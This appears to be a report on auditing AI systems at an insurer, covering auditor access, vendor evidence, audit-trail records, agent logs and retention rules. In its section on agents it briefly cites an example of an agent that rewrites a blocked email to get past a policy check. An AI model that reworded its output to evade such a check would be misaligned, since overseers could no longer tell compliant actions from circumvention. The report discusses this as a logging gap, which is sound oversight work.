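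Technical information is also the most dangerous to share, so the paper proposes giving auditors different levels of access. General auditors read policies and governance documents through ordinary company systems. Technical specialists examine sensitive material in a "clean room", a closed computing environment from which they can't export data. The developer can also limit how long they have access and how many queries they make. OpenAI used such limits when it let Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, inspect the hidden reasoning of two models for signs of deception.

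The insurer has no model weights to protect, but its claim files contain medical reports. One auditor could have read-only access to the full files while her colleagues work with copies that omit names and diagnoses. The access agreement should also cover the prompt's history, the reviewers' activity records and some of the reviewers' time.

An auditor with less access can still reach a narrower conclusion. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether somebody could retrain an open model to have dangerous capabilities. METR worked from documents and did not have the weights or run its own tests, so it could assess the method but not confirm the results. An auditor in this position should offer only limited assurance and explain what she could not examine.

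### Obtaining evidence from the vendor

The auditor can inspect the vendor's records only if the contract allows it, so the time to ask for evidence is before the insurer signs or renews, while the vendor still wants the insurer's business.

| What to obtain | What it covers | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rights | Permission for the insurer, or a firm it appoints, to inspect records and question staff | Everything, until somebody uses the right |
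| Log exports | The vendor's entries for the insurer's requests, in a form the auditor can compare with the insurer's own | Whether the vendor's entries are complete |
| Change notices | The date and nature of a change to the model or service, preferably in advance | The effect on the insurer's claims, and any change the vendor did not announce |
| SOC 2 report | An independent accountant's examination of the vendor's controls over security and, if the vendor chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy | Whether the model's recommendations are right, and anything outside the report's scope and dates |
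| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body's conclusion that the vendor's AI management system meets the standard | The accuracy of any particular model, and its behaviour with the insurer's prompt and documents |

A Type 1 SOC 2 report covers the design of controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated over a period, often six or twelve months, so the auditor should ask for Type 2. She should check that it covers the service the insurer buys, then read the exceptions and the list of controls that customers must run themselves. If that list includes removing former employees' access, somebody at the insurer has to do it. "Processing integrity" concerns whether the system processes data completely, correctly and on time. It doesn't cover the model's accuracy, so a system can meet this standard and still deliver a bad recommendation.

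If the vendor has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the auditor should ask for its scope and the vendor's statement of which controls it applies. The certificate might cover only one office or product line and leave out the service behind the claims assistant. Gomez and colleagues note that frontier developers display security certificates and commission tests of particular models, but find little evidence of assurance over the developers' overall governance or their compliance with their own safety frameworks.

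A large vendor may refuse to admit each customer's auditors and offer these reports instead. Several insurers can then appoint one auditor for all of them. EU insurers have some legal support, because the Digital Operational Resilience Act requires contracts for technology behind critical or important functions to include rights of access, inspection and audit. An insurer will need to settle with its lawyers, before the negotiation, whether claims handling counts as such a function.

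Documentation is easier to get than permission to inspect. The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI commits model providers that sign it to giving documentation to "downstream providers", the companies that build AI systems on their models. Signatories also commit to answering further requests within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances, if a downstream provider needs the information to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to comply with the EU's AI Act. They keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model's release. An insurer that built its own assistant on the model may qualify as a downstream provider, while one that bought a finished product may have to ask through its supplier. The commitment doesn't give either insurer a right to inspect anything.

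### Staffing the audit and keeping it independent

Auditing the claims assistant requires someone who understands insurance claims, someone who can draw and interpret a sample, and someone who can read logs and knows how language models fail. One person rarely has all these skills. COSO suggests organisations may need to recruit people who understand AI into their audit departments, which takes time.

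Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff the internal audit function. An in-house team knows the organisation and keeps sensitive data inside it, but outsiders may doubt its independence. A fully outsourced team is quick to set up and looks independent, but it knows less about daily practice and needs data to leave the organisation. Under co-sourcing, an internal chief audit executive keeps control of the plan and brings in specialists for particular jobs. They think this offers the best balance, though it takes more coordination. An organisation can also change its approach over time. The British bank Monzo moved from an outsourced function to a co-sourced one and then to a largely in-house team between 2018 and 2024.

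Co-sourcing seems sensible for the claims assistant. The insurer's auditors can examine approvals and reviewers' work, and an outside specialist can help test the model. The chief audit executive still has to understand the specialist's method well enough to defend the conclusion to the board.

Managers tend to ask skilled auditors for help. An auditor who knows AI might, for example, design the checklist that reviewers use before they refuse an insurance claim. She should not later give assurance that the checklist works. The IIA's Standards presume that an auditor's objectivity is impaired if she assesses an activity she was responsible for within the previous 12 months. A year seems short if the insurer is still using her design, and it would be safer for somebody else to audit the checklist until that design is replaced. If she is the department's only AI specialist, that person will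 probably have to come from outside.

The boundary between advice and design can be hard to see. An auditor may propose the criterion that reviewers must check the claimant's documents before a refusal. If she also chooses the fields on the reviewer's screen and the warning for unopened documents, she has designed the control. The chief audit executive should record who gave what advice and check that record for conflicts when assigning the next audit. The same restriction applies to outside firms, so a consultancy that configured the claims assistant is a poor choice to audit it, even if it sends different people.

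### Internal audit at the AI developers

The insurer's auditor must take much of the vendor's work on trust, so it matters whether anyone independent checks that work inside the vendor. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argued that the leading developers should have internal audit functions, as banks and listed companies do. From public information, he found that none of them seemed to have one.

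Schuett starts with the board, whose non-executive directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. Executives may prefer to report good news. A chief audit executive can tell the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's account of how large a risk is. Schuett also thinks auditors could examine how a developer tests its models. The people who build a model often run the tests and have reasons to want it released, so they might play down a worrying result. Staff who fear retaliation could bring concerns to the auditors, who could take them directly to the board.

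Schuett acknowledges that audits create friction and can delay a release by weeks or months, that managers can gain informal influence over formally independent auditors, and that the benefits depend on individuals with a rare combination of skills. He still supports internal audit, treating these as problems to manage, and recommends external assurance alongside it.

He responds to the concern about friction by arguing that a delay may also benefit the developer, and cites the $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after its chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. An audit of risk management might not have caught those mistakes, however. His evidence that internal audit works comes from other industries, where studies associate it with stronger controls and less fraud, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have auditors. It is still reasonable to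 try internal audit at AI developers, though nobody has yet measured its benefit there.

The EU has since given the idea some official support. Commitment 8 in the safety chapter of its *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies to signatories whose models pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk, meaning they could cause harm on a very large scale. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring these risks, and for assuring the board or another independent body that the company's measures are adequate. Boards must also check whether those responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

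A developer can satisfy the commitment on responsibilities by giving oversight to a board committee, keeping risk monitoring separate from research and product development, and making somebody such as a chief audit executive responsible for assurance. That person should have the support of an internal audit function "or equivalent", with external assurance as appropriate. Smaller companies can have the supervisory part of the board assess the measures periodically. Because the wording allows an "equivalent", a developer could meet the commitment without an internal audit function that the IIA would recognise, so a customer should ask who provides the assurance and to whom that person reports.

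As of early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have announced an internal audit function specifically for the risks of its most capable models. Some have published material that comes close. Microsoft's *AI solution overviews* describe a corporate internal audit department that uses AI agents to test whole sets of high-risk data, but they don't describe audits of frontier models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* summarises how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks under the Code. Such a framework gives auditors criteria, but someone independent of management still has to test against them.

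Anthropic has a team that looks for ways its safety methods could fail, and METR has reviewed one of the company's risk reports. An internal team like this serves as a third line only if it is independent of management and reports to the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company listed its shares on Nasdaq, describes a trust whose financially disinterested trustees can generally elect a majority of the directors. The trust can make the board more independent, but the directors still need reliable information about what happens inside the company. The listing doesn't ensure that Anthropic has an internal audit function, because Nasdaq, unlike the New York Stock Exchange, has not required its companies to have one.

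## The records needed to reconstruct an output and a decision

On 9 March 2026 the invented insurer refuses claim 2417, for €6,400 of water damage under a kitchen floor. The claims assistant recommended refusal and a reviewer agreed. On 9 November the claimant complains that nobody can have read her plumber's report that the pipe had burst overnight in a frost. By then the insurer has reworded its policy documents, the vendor has released a newer model, and the reviewer, who handles about a hundred claims a day, doesn't remember the case.

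Whoever investigates the complaint depends on what the insurer recorded at the time. She has to answer six questions:

1. What did the system receive?
2. Which configuration was live?
3. What did the model produce?
4. What did the reviewer see and do?
5. What took effect?
6. Who had approved the configuration?

### From questions to fields

To find out what the system received, the investigator needs the exact text the insurer's software sent to the model. The claimant's upload is not enough, because the software may have dropped a page or misread a scan.

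The configuration is everything besides the input that shapes an output: the model version, system prompt, settings, retrieved documents, tools and filters. Most of it stays the same for weeks, so the insurer can list the parts once, give the list an identifier such as C-41, and put that identifier in every record. The retrieved passages differ from claim to claim, so the software has to record them each time. It should also record the model name it requested and the version that produced the output, because a vendor may accept a general name and run a specific dated version.

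The record should include the model's full response, any failed attempts and anything a filter removed. It should also show what the reviewer saw on screen, which documents she opened, what she decided, when and why. The claims system's records should confirm what took effect, since a click can fail to register and a supervisor can later reverse a refusal. Finally, the investigator needs the names of the people who wrote and approved the configuration, along with their authority and reasons.

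These fields belong in three kinds of record. An output record covers one model response, with its input and configuration. A decision record covers the action that followed, and a change record covers one configuration change and its approval.

The configuration, output and decision records are worth keeping separate because they don't match one to one. The insurer produces 40,000 outputs a month but may change the configuration only three times. A reviewer who asks for a second recommendation makes one decision on two outputs. Each decision record contains the identifiers of its outputs, and each output record contains the identifier of its configuration. The investigator can then start from the refusal letter and work back to the person who approved the prompt. She can also work forwards from a faulty change to every claimant it may have affected, which matters more if claim 2417 is one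 of hundreds.

A single missing field can prevent an auditor from checking a rule, however many entries the log contains. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains this for rules that a computer can check. Such a check can find that the system complied, that it violated the rule, or that the result is undecidable from the record. If a field that the rule needs is absent from every step that could settle the result, the result is always undecidable. The paper calls this "not a deep result", but it has practical consequences. Suppose the insurer requires reviewers to open the claimant's documents before refusing a claim, but the software doesn't record which documents they open. Nobody can then check whether reviewers followed the rule for any claim that month, and the auditor should report that she could not reach a conclusion.

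### Why prompts and responses are not enough

A manager may well offer the auditor a log of prompts and responses as an audit trail. For claim 2417, such a log might contain the claim form, an instruction to assess it, and a recommendation to refuse the claim under clause 4.2 of the policy.

The investigator looks up clause 4.2 in November. In March it excluded damage from gradual leaks, but in June the insurer reworded it to also exclude frost damage in unheated rooms. If she reads only the current clause, she might uphold the refusal for a reason that didn't exist when the insurer refused the claim. Running the document search again won't help, because it now returns the June wording.

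The log also doesn't record what the reviewer did, so the investigator can't tell from it whether she read the claim file or even made the decision. If she had overridden a recommendation to pay, the investigator would find that recommendation beside a refused claim, with nothing to explain the difference.

### An audit trail for the whole life cycle

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) contains the fullest published scheme for linking technical records with approvals. In one scenario, which resembles the insurer's problem, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards a mortgage that the underwriters later find unsuitable. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version, prompt template and settings were live, and who approved them. Ojewale et al. argue that in many organisations this information is scattered across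 experiment trackers, deployment logs, configuration files and emails.

They propose one time-ordered record of events, which covers a model from its training data to its incidents in use:

| Stage | What the trail records | Who can record it for the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Sources and licences of the data, training configuration, tests and the decision to release | The vendor |
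| Choice of a base model | Name and version, how the organisation obtained it, restrictions, intended and excluded uses, and the owner | The insurer |
| Adaptation and evaluation | Training data or prompts, search indexes and tools, test results, and who authorised release on what conditions | Mostly the insurer |
| Deployment | What went live, where and when, the settings, who can change it or roll it back, and any pilot | The insurer |
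| Operation | Use, triggered safeguards, signs of drift, incidents and what staff did about them | Both |

Human decisions are events in the same record. An approval authorises something, such as a dataset or a wider rollout. A risk waiver permits a departure from a normal control for a limited time or purpose, and an attestation states that something is true, for instance that a test is complete. Each entry lists the person responsible, the reason, the systems covered, any conditions and the supporting documents. Waivers are much easier to audit in this record than in somebody's inbox, because an auditor can list every waiver that expired while the departure continued.

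The architecture has three layers. In the capture layer, small pieces of code called emitters record events such as settings changes, and staff enter their approvals through a form. The store layer keeps these entries in a file that software can only add to, with a hash chain that reveals later changes. Auditors work in the use layer to check the file, rebuild a timeline, compare two versions and export evidence. The system can also log those exports to record who inspected what.

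All events share a core schema of fixed fields: an event identifier, the time, the system, the actor, the event type, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, free-form details, two hashes that link the entry to the one before it, and an optional signature. An industry can add requirements in a "profile". A profile for high-risk systems might require an approval before any entry that marks a deployment as complete. Software could then list the deployments without an approval, which would automate much of the auditor's test of prompt changes.

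The insurer can't record what happened while the vendor trained the model. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the vendor publish signed pointers, which are signed references to entries in its own trail, along with a few harmless details such as the model version and file hashes. The insurer's auditor can then confirm that an entry exists and belongs to the model she is auditing, but she still can't read the vendor's test results or tell whether they were good.

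The paper calls for structured links between outputs and the decisions they influence, but the core schema has no field for a claim number or a decision. To use the scheme for a disputed claim, the insurer would have to add these in a profile. The paper's open-source Python library shows that the scheme can be built into standard training and serving tools, but the paper leaves to future research how auditors use such trails and whether the trails change anybody's behaviour.

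An audit trail can show that a prompt changed on Tuesday and that refusals rose on Wednesday, but not that the change caused the rise.

### COSO's items beside the scheme

COSO's guidance on generative AI focuses on records of individual outputs. For systems that affect something significant, it calls for an AI "bill of materials" with enough information for an investigation, such as logs of prompts, outputs and system messages, the model version, parameters and plugins. Its principle on information quality has a similar list that adds inputs, references to sources, configuration versions and any confidence scores (numbers meant to show how likely an output is to be correct).

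| Question | COSO's items | Ojewale and colleagues' events and fields | What the insurer should add |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the system receive? | Prompts, inputs and references to sources | Hashes or redacted summaries, pointing to fuller logs | The wording of the retrieved passages, and any text the software cut |
| Which configuration was live? | Model and configuration versions, system messages, parameters and plugins | Model and deployment identifiers, with events for changed settings | The model that answered, if it differs from the one requested |
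| What did the model produce? | Outputs and confidence scores | A hash or summary of the response, and triggered safeguards | Failed attempts and retries |
| What did the reviewer see and do? | Reasons for overriding the system, in some uses | A link from the output to a decision | The screen, the documents she opened, and her reasons for agreeing |
| What took effect? | Full trails for transactions posted without a person | Incidents and remedies | Confirmation from the claims system |
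| Who approved the configuration? | Documented approvals for changes | Approvals, waivers and attestations | Proof that the approver had the authority at that date |

COSO's list covers content better and the academic scheme covers approvals better, so an insurer would benefit from combining them. Both include little about the reviewer. COSO asks for reasons only when a reviewer overrides an output, so a reviewer who simply agrees leaves no reasons on file.

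The Australian Government's AI technical standard is more explicit about authority. *Statement 4* suggests that agencies record the system's version and who modified the system, under what authority and why. It also lists logging settings that agencies can configure, including whether to capture inputs and outputs. Anyone who can turn off that capture can create a gap in the evidence, so the insurer should treat the setting as part of the configuration and require approval to change it.

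### The record of one refused claim

If the invented insurer had kept all these fields, the investigator could open the following output record for claim 2417.

| Field | Value | What nobody could tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Output identifier and claim number | O-88213, claim 2417 | Which response belongs to this claim |
| Time | 9 March 2026, 10:14:07 | Whether the output came before or after a change |
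| Input as sent | Claim form, and page 1 of a two-page plumber's report | Whether the model received the claimant's evidence |
| Retrieved passage | Clause 4.2, policy wording version 7, with its text | Which rule the model had in front of it |
| Model requested and model that answered | The vendor's general model name, and its version of 14 January | Whether the vendor had changed the model |
| Configuration | C-41 | Which prompt, settings, search index, tools and filters applied |
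| Response | "Refuse. Damage from a gradual leak, excluded by clause 4.2" | What the system recommended, and on what stated ground |
| Attempts and filters | First attempt, nothing removed | Whether the software had discarded a different answer |

The decision record covers the next few minutes and everything that followed from them.

| Field | Value | What nobody could tell without it |
|---|---|---|
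| Decision and output identifiers | D-70956, based on O-88213 | Which recommendation the reviewer was considering |
| Reviewer and authority | R-118, who may refuse claims up to €10,000 | Who decided, and whether she was allowed to |
| Screen | Summary and recommendation, screen version 5 | Whether she could have noticed the missing page |
| Documents opened | Claim form only | Whether she checked the evidence herself |
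| Action and time | Refused at 10:32:40 | Whether she followed or overrode the system |
| Reason | "Gradual leak" | What she thought justified the refusal |
| Effect | Claims system confirms refusal at 10:32:41, letter sent on 10 March | Whether the refusal reached the claimant |
| Later events | Complaint on 9 November | Whether anybody has already reversed the decision |

The identifier C-41 leads to the change record.

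| Field | Value | What nobody could tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Change | C-41 replaces C-40 and sends only the first page of each attachment | What differed from the previous configuration |
| Author and reason | Developer D-07, to reduce the vendor's charges | Who made the change, and why |
| Approver, authority and time | Claims technology manager M-03, under the change policy, 2 March | Whether a second person with authority agreed beforehand |
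| Tests | 200 old claims, all with one-page attachments | What the approver knew about the effects |
| Waiver | M-03 postpones tests of longer attachments until 31 March | Whether somebody knowingly accepted the gap |
| Live period | 3 March to 28 April | Which other claims went through C-41 |

The plumber described the burst on page 2. The investigator can now see that the model never received that page, that the reviewer didn't open the report, and that a manager approved the cut before anyone tested it on longer documents. She can also find every other claim with a long attachment between 3 March and 28 April. She can't tell from the record whether the model would have recommended payment if it had received both pages, but the insurer can reassess the claim without knowing that.

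Without a record of the input sent to the model, she would probably have blamed the model. The full report is in the claim file, so anyone reading it would assume the model had received it too.

### When the system is an agent

The insurer's cancellation agent, also hypothetical, needs a longer record because it takes several steps without human approval. It receives a fraud alert, searches for earlier claims, asks a second agent to compare bank accounts, and cancels the policy. The record has to show which step led to which, so each step's entry includes the identifier of the step that triggered it.

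| Step | Parent | Agent and permission | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Cancellation agent, version 3, started by the fraud team's alert | Review policy 5530 | Calls steps 2 to 5 |
| 2 | 1 | Cancellation agent, may read claims | Search for earlier claims | Three in six months |
| 3 | 1 | Identity agent, may read customer records for this task only | Compare bank accounts | Same account on another policy |
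| 4 | 1 | Cancellation agent, may cancel policies | Cancel policy 5530 | No reply within 30 seconds |
| 5 | 1 | Cancellation agent, may cancel policies | Repeat the cancellation | Policy system confirms it at 14:06 |

Step 4 is worth recording because, if the policy system did carry out the first request, the customer might receive two letters, and only this entry would explain why. Nian and colleagues give a more serious example. An agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the email, and a person approves the second version. If the log shows only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell an ordinary message from an attempt to get around the rule. Nian and colleagues find that current tools rarely represent retries, fallbacks, approvals and handovers between agents as identifiable phases. They also point out that the events in Ojewale and colleagues'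 scheme cover a model's life from fine-tuning to monitoring, but omit the tool calls and delegation that make up an agent's work.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for agent logs, separates what the model proposed from what actually ran. The two can differ if software between the model and the policy system alters a request, for example by filling in a missing policy number. It also records the observable outcome of each action instead of the agent's interpretation of it. An agent's message that it has cancelled a policy is generated text, so the confirmation should come from the policy system. The sample log entry in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the calling and the called agent, the parent step, the permissions and an outcome of "completed", "failed" or "rejected". The called agent's own server writes this entry, so someone still has to check "completed"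 against the system that the agent acted on.

When one agent delegates to another, it can be unclear whose authority an action rests on. Suppose a cancellation agent may not read medical files but an identity agent may. If the first asks the second for a diagnosis, each call looks legitimate on its own. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore proposes an evidence record that includes the whole chain of authority, from the person who started the task through every intermediary, with the limits each one added. The record also identifies the policy clauses behind the decision and shows whether each safeguard operated as instructed. Corrections go in a new record that refers to the original, which stays unedited, so an auditor can see both the mistake and the correction.

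*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that a log entry marking a result as "verified" also name who or what checked it, the evidence used, how separate the checker was from the agent that acted, and when the checker stopped checking. If the identity agent runs on the same model as the cancellation agent, its agreement is weaker evidence than a match in the bank's own records.

The sources disagree about recording an agent's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers record it, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. *Agent Flight Recorder* deliberately omits raw reasoning and records the proposed action. The proposed action is the more important of the two because an auditor can compare it directly with the action that ran.

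The Singapore document also divides responsibility for logging. Developers build the logging, deployers configure it for their own use and protect the logs, and the operator of the orchestration layer (the software that coordinates several agents) keeps the trail coherent across agents and organisations. This last duty is easy to neglect when the identity agent belongs to a vendor, so the insurer should specify in the contract who records the handover.

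Recording all this need not slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record, added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 consecutive calls. The delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. These figures don't include the work of storing and reading the records. Aegis also recorded which agent carried out an action better than it recorded the full chain of delegation behind it.

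Working out afterwards which agent did what is much harder. The same paper describes a method that hides statistical signals in each agent's text so that an auditor can later tell the agents apart. With all the agents' names removed, it reached attribution rates between 21% and 25%, compared with at most about 4% for the other methods. An insurer could hardly rely on rates this low to defend cancelling a policy, even though they are an improvement.

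### Tracing conventions

Software teams already have tools for recording chains of steps. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, supplies common names and formats for the data programs produce about their own operation. Its basic unit is the span, a timed entry for one operation that can point to a parent span. The spans for one task form a trace. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define spans for calling a model, retrieving documents and running a tool. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* add fields for an agent's identifier, name and version.

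An auditor should be pleased to find these in use, because common field names let her follow a task through software from several suppliers. The default settings, however, serve engineers who want to find faults, and several of them leave gaps in an audit trail:

- Tools that follow the conventions should not record system instructions, inputs or outputs unless somebody switches this on. The parameters and results of tool calls are optional too.
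- An entry for a retrieved document needs only an identifier and a relevance score. For claim 2417, that would identify the policy document without showing whether the model received the March or the June wording.
- The software may cut long messages short, and tracing systems often keep only a sample of traces to save money. A 10% sample would probably not include the disputed claim.
- The standard fields have no place for a reviewer's decision or for the permissions that one agent delegates to another, so the insurer must add its own.

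For production systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting a reference to it in the span. This suits an insurer because its engineers can examine delays and errors without being able to read medical reports.

The conventions are also still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, and that by 21 August they were still marked as in development and had no official release. Between versions 1.37 and 1.41, according to the database vendor Greptime (2026), the field that names the model's provider was renamed, document retrieval got its own span, and the span for calling an agent was split in two. An auditor who searches a year of logs for the old provider field would find nothing after the change and might conclude that the system had stopped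 running. Each log entry should therefore include the version of the conventions it follows.

### How much to record

The insurer has to apply COSO's rule of proportionate documentation before it knows which cases will go wrong. It might be tempted to keep full records only for expensive claims, but if a faulty prompt wrongly refuses 5,000 claims of €200 each, claimants lose €1 million. The harm that a system could do across all its cases is a better guide than the value of a single one. For the three invented systems, the insurer could settle on these depths:

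| Invented system | Depth of recording |
|---|---|
| Email sorter | The email's identifier, chosen department, configuration and time for every email, with the full input and output for a random 1% |
| Claims assistant | Complete output and decision records for every claim, whether paid or refused |
| Cancellation agent | Every step, permission and result, and no cancellation until the software has saved the record |

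Keeping full records only for refused claims would save some space, but the auditor could not look for wrongful payments or check whether the insurer had paid similar claims from other people. Storage is also cheap. If the text of one claim takes up 200 kilobytes, 40,000 claims a month take up 8 gigabytes.

The insurer can show that its reviewers decide independently only with records of what they opened and decided. COSO allows less evidence where nobody relies on the AI's output, but the auditor should be wary if managers cite their reviewers' independence as a reason to drop these records.

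The better reason to record less is that the content is sensitive. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the audit trail hold hashes and redacted summaries, which point to fuller logs with stricter access controls. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same code, and a changed file almost certainly gives a different one. The code doesn't contain the file, so a hash can replace content only if the content is kept somewhere else. The insurer already keeps the plumber's report in the claim file, so a hash in the output record is enough to show whether the report has changed since March. If the insurer deletes the report, nobody can use the hash to find out what the plumber wrote.

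A reference such as "policy wording, version 7" likewise works only if the document store keeps version 7 after version 8 replaces it and nobody edits version 7 in place. A link to "the current policy wording" no longer leads to the text that was used once the wording changes.

The insurer can avoid storing the same policy clauses 40,000 times a month by storing each document once, recording which passages the software used and in what order, and keeping a hash of the complete text sent to the model. An investigator can then reassemble the text and recalculate the hash. If the hashes match, she has exactly what the model received. If they don't, she knows that something is missing, though she may not find out what. A summary can't replace the text, because whoever wrote it chose what to leave out.

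Hashing also protects short content less than it seems to. Someone who has a plain hash of one of 500 diagnosis codes can identify the code by hashing all 500 and comparing each result with it, so short personal details need encryption or restricted access instead.

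## How long records must be kept, and the limits privacy sets

In the invented claim 2417, the claimant complained eight months after the refusal. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk AI systems for at least six months. If the insurer had kept its logs for only that minimum, it would have deleted the output record on 9 September, two months before the complaint arrived. But the insurer shouldn't keep everything forever either, because data protection law may require it to delete the medical reports in the records. It therefore needs to set and justify a retention period for each kind of record.

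### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the Act concerns what a high-risk system must be able to do. It must technically allow the automatic recording of events throughout its lifetime. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must capture events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a "substantial modification" (roughly, an unplanned change that affects its compliance or its purpose)
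- helping the provider monitor the system after release
- helping the deployer monitor the system in operation

Article 12 lists minimum contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. For all other high-risk systems, the article doesn't mention the prompt, the model version or the reviewer. A provider could plausibly comply with it and still lack most of the fields the investigator used for claim 2417, so an auditor who is told that a system "meets Article 12" should still ask to see a record.

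Article 19 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) gives deployers a similar duty. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

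Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. If part of the log is on a vendor's servers and the deployer can't export it, the deployer has no duty to keep that part, so the contract has to ensure it is kept.

Article 18 requires providers to keep the technical documentation, which describes the system's design and testing, for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. In the fifth year, an authority could therefore find a full description of the system but no record of how it affected any particular person.

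None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them without changing their wording. It came into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. A system already in use before its date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

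The claims assistant would probably not count as high-risk, because Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but not decisions on water damage claims. If the insurer used a similar system to price health policies, it might have the provider's duties as well as the deployer's, because a company that builds a system on someone else's model and puts it into service under its own name is the provider of that system. The vendor would still be the provider of the model.

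### Two unfinished logging standards

Two technical standards on logging, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, are supposed to supply the detail that Article 12 leaves out. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard contains the technical specification and the European one connects it to the AI Act. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding legal requirements.

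The draft international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), groups the events that trigger a log entry under operation (such as a software error or a user's request), automated monitoring (such as signs of model drift) and human oversight (such as a person's intervention). Providers choose which events to log according to risk. They must document their reasons, any limits that privacy imposes, their retention policy, and how the system handles failures such as a full log memory. An auditor could usefully ask about failure handling now, because a system that keeps running when it can't write its log leaves no evidence of what it did during that time.

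According to the technology association VDE's summary of the draft's storage clause in *EU AI Act* (2025), organisations should keep long term only the logs they need for regulatory or legal purposes, and should decide who may read, write or delete them. They may give logs to a third party only if the recipient can store them securely and delete them once they are no longer needed.

If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), requires the provider to keep the logs until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. This is better than a fixed six months, because people can take years to discover that a system has harmed them. It is also harder to audit, since somebody has to estimate how long discovery takes and defend the estimate.

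The draft's definition of traceability is narrower than an investigator might want. Under it, the logs should let an authority or the provider verify that the system was operating consistently with the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. A log could meet this definition without showing which documents a reviewer opened before refusing a claim.

In October 2025 the European standards bodies adopted measures to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Smith reports that by June 2026 the international standard had reached its final draft, while the European one had only just gone out for comment. In July, Luxembourg's standards portal still listed both as under development (Portail Qualité, *AI Act and Standardization*, 2026). Neither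 appears to be out in final form as of early December 2026. The catalogue entry for the European draft gives a publication date of 30 May 2027, which would leave providers six months before the first duties start.

As with the OCC's framework for bank examiners, an auditor can test against these drafts only once the board has adopted them as criteria.

### What US rules require

The United States has no general equivalent of Articles 19 and 26(6), so retention duties depend on the industry, the state and the kind of decision. The first, second and last rules in this table come from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

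| Rule | Who keeps the records | What they keep | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Securities brokers and dealers | Communications about their business, and core accounts such as ledgers | Three years for communications, six for core accounts |
| SEC Rule 204-2 | Registered investment advisers | Listed books and records, including written advice and orders | Generally five years |
| California's employment regulations | Employers | Job applications, selection criteria and automated-decision system data | Four years |
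| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Organisations that use covered decision technology | Records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance | At least three years after the decision |
| SEC Regulation S-X, Rule 2-06 | External auditors of public companies and funds | Papers from the audit or review | Seven years after it ends |

The two books-and-records rules for securities firms list the types of record firms must keep, whether a person or a program wrote them. If a broker's chatbot writes to a customer about an investment, the broker has to keep the message. It is less clear whether the rule covers the system prompt and retrieved documents used to produce the message, so a broker might keep the message but be unable to explain why the chatbot wrote it.

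A California rule that took effect on 1 October 2025 raised the retention period from two years to four. It also added automated-decision system data to the list of required records, in text quoted by Data Protection Report's *California's anti-employment discrimination regulations now include AI, expand retention requirements* (2025). The rule would apply to software that an insurer uses to screen job applicants in California, but not to software that assesses claims. The regulations also make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination case, so an employer has good reason to keep its test results for as long as its records of decisions.

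Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before it took effect. The governor signed the new law on 14 May 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives its starting date as 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it. The new law covers automated technology that materially influences "consequential decisions" about people, including decisions about insurance, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026). A recommendation that a reviewer usually follows could well count as material influence, but an insurer with customers in Colorado should ask its lawyers whether the law covers claims decisions.

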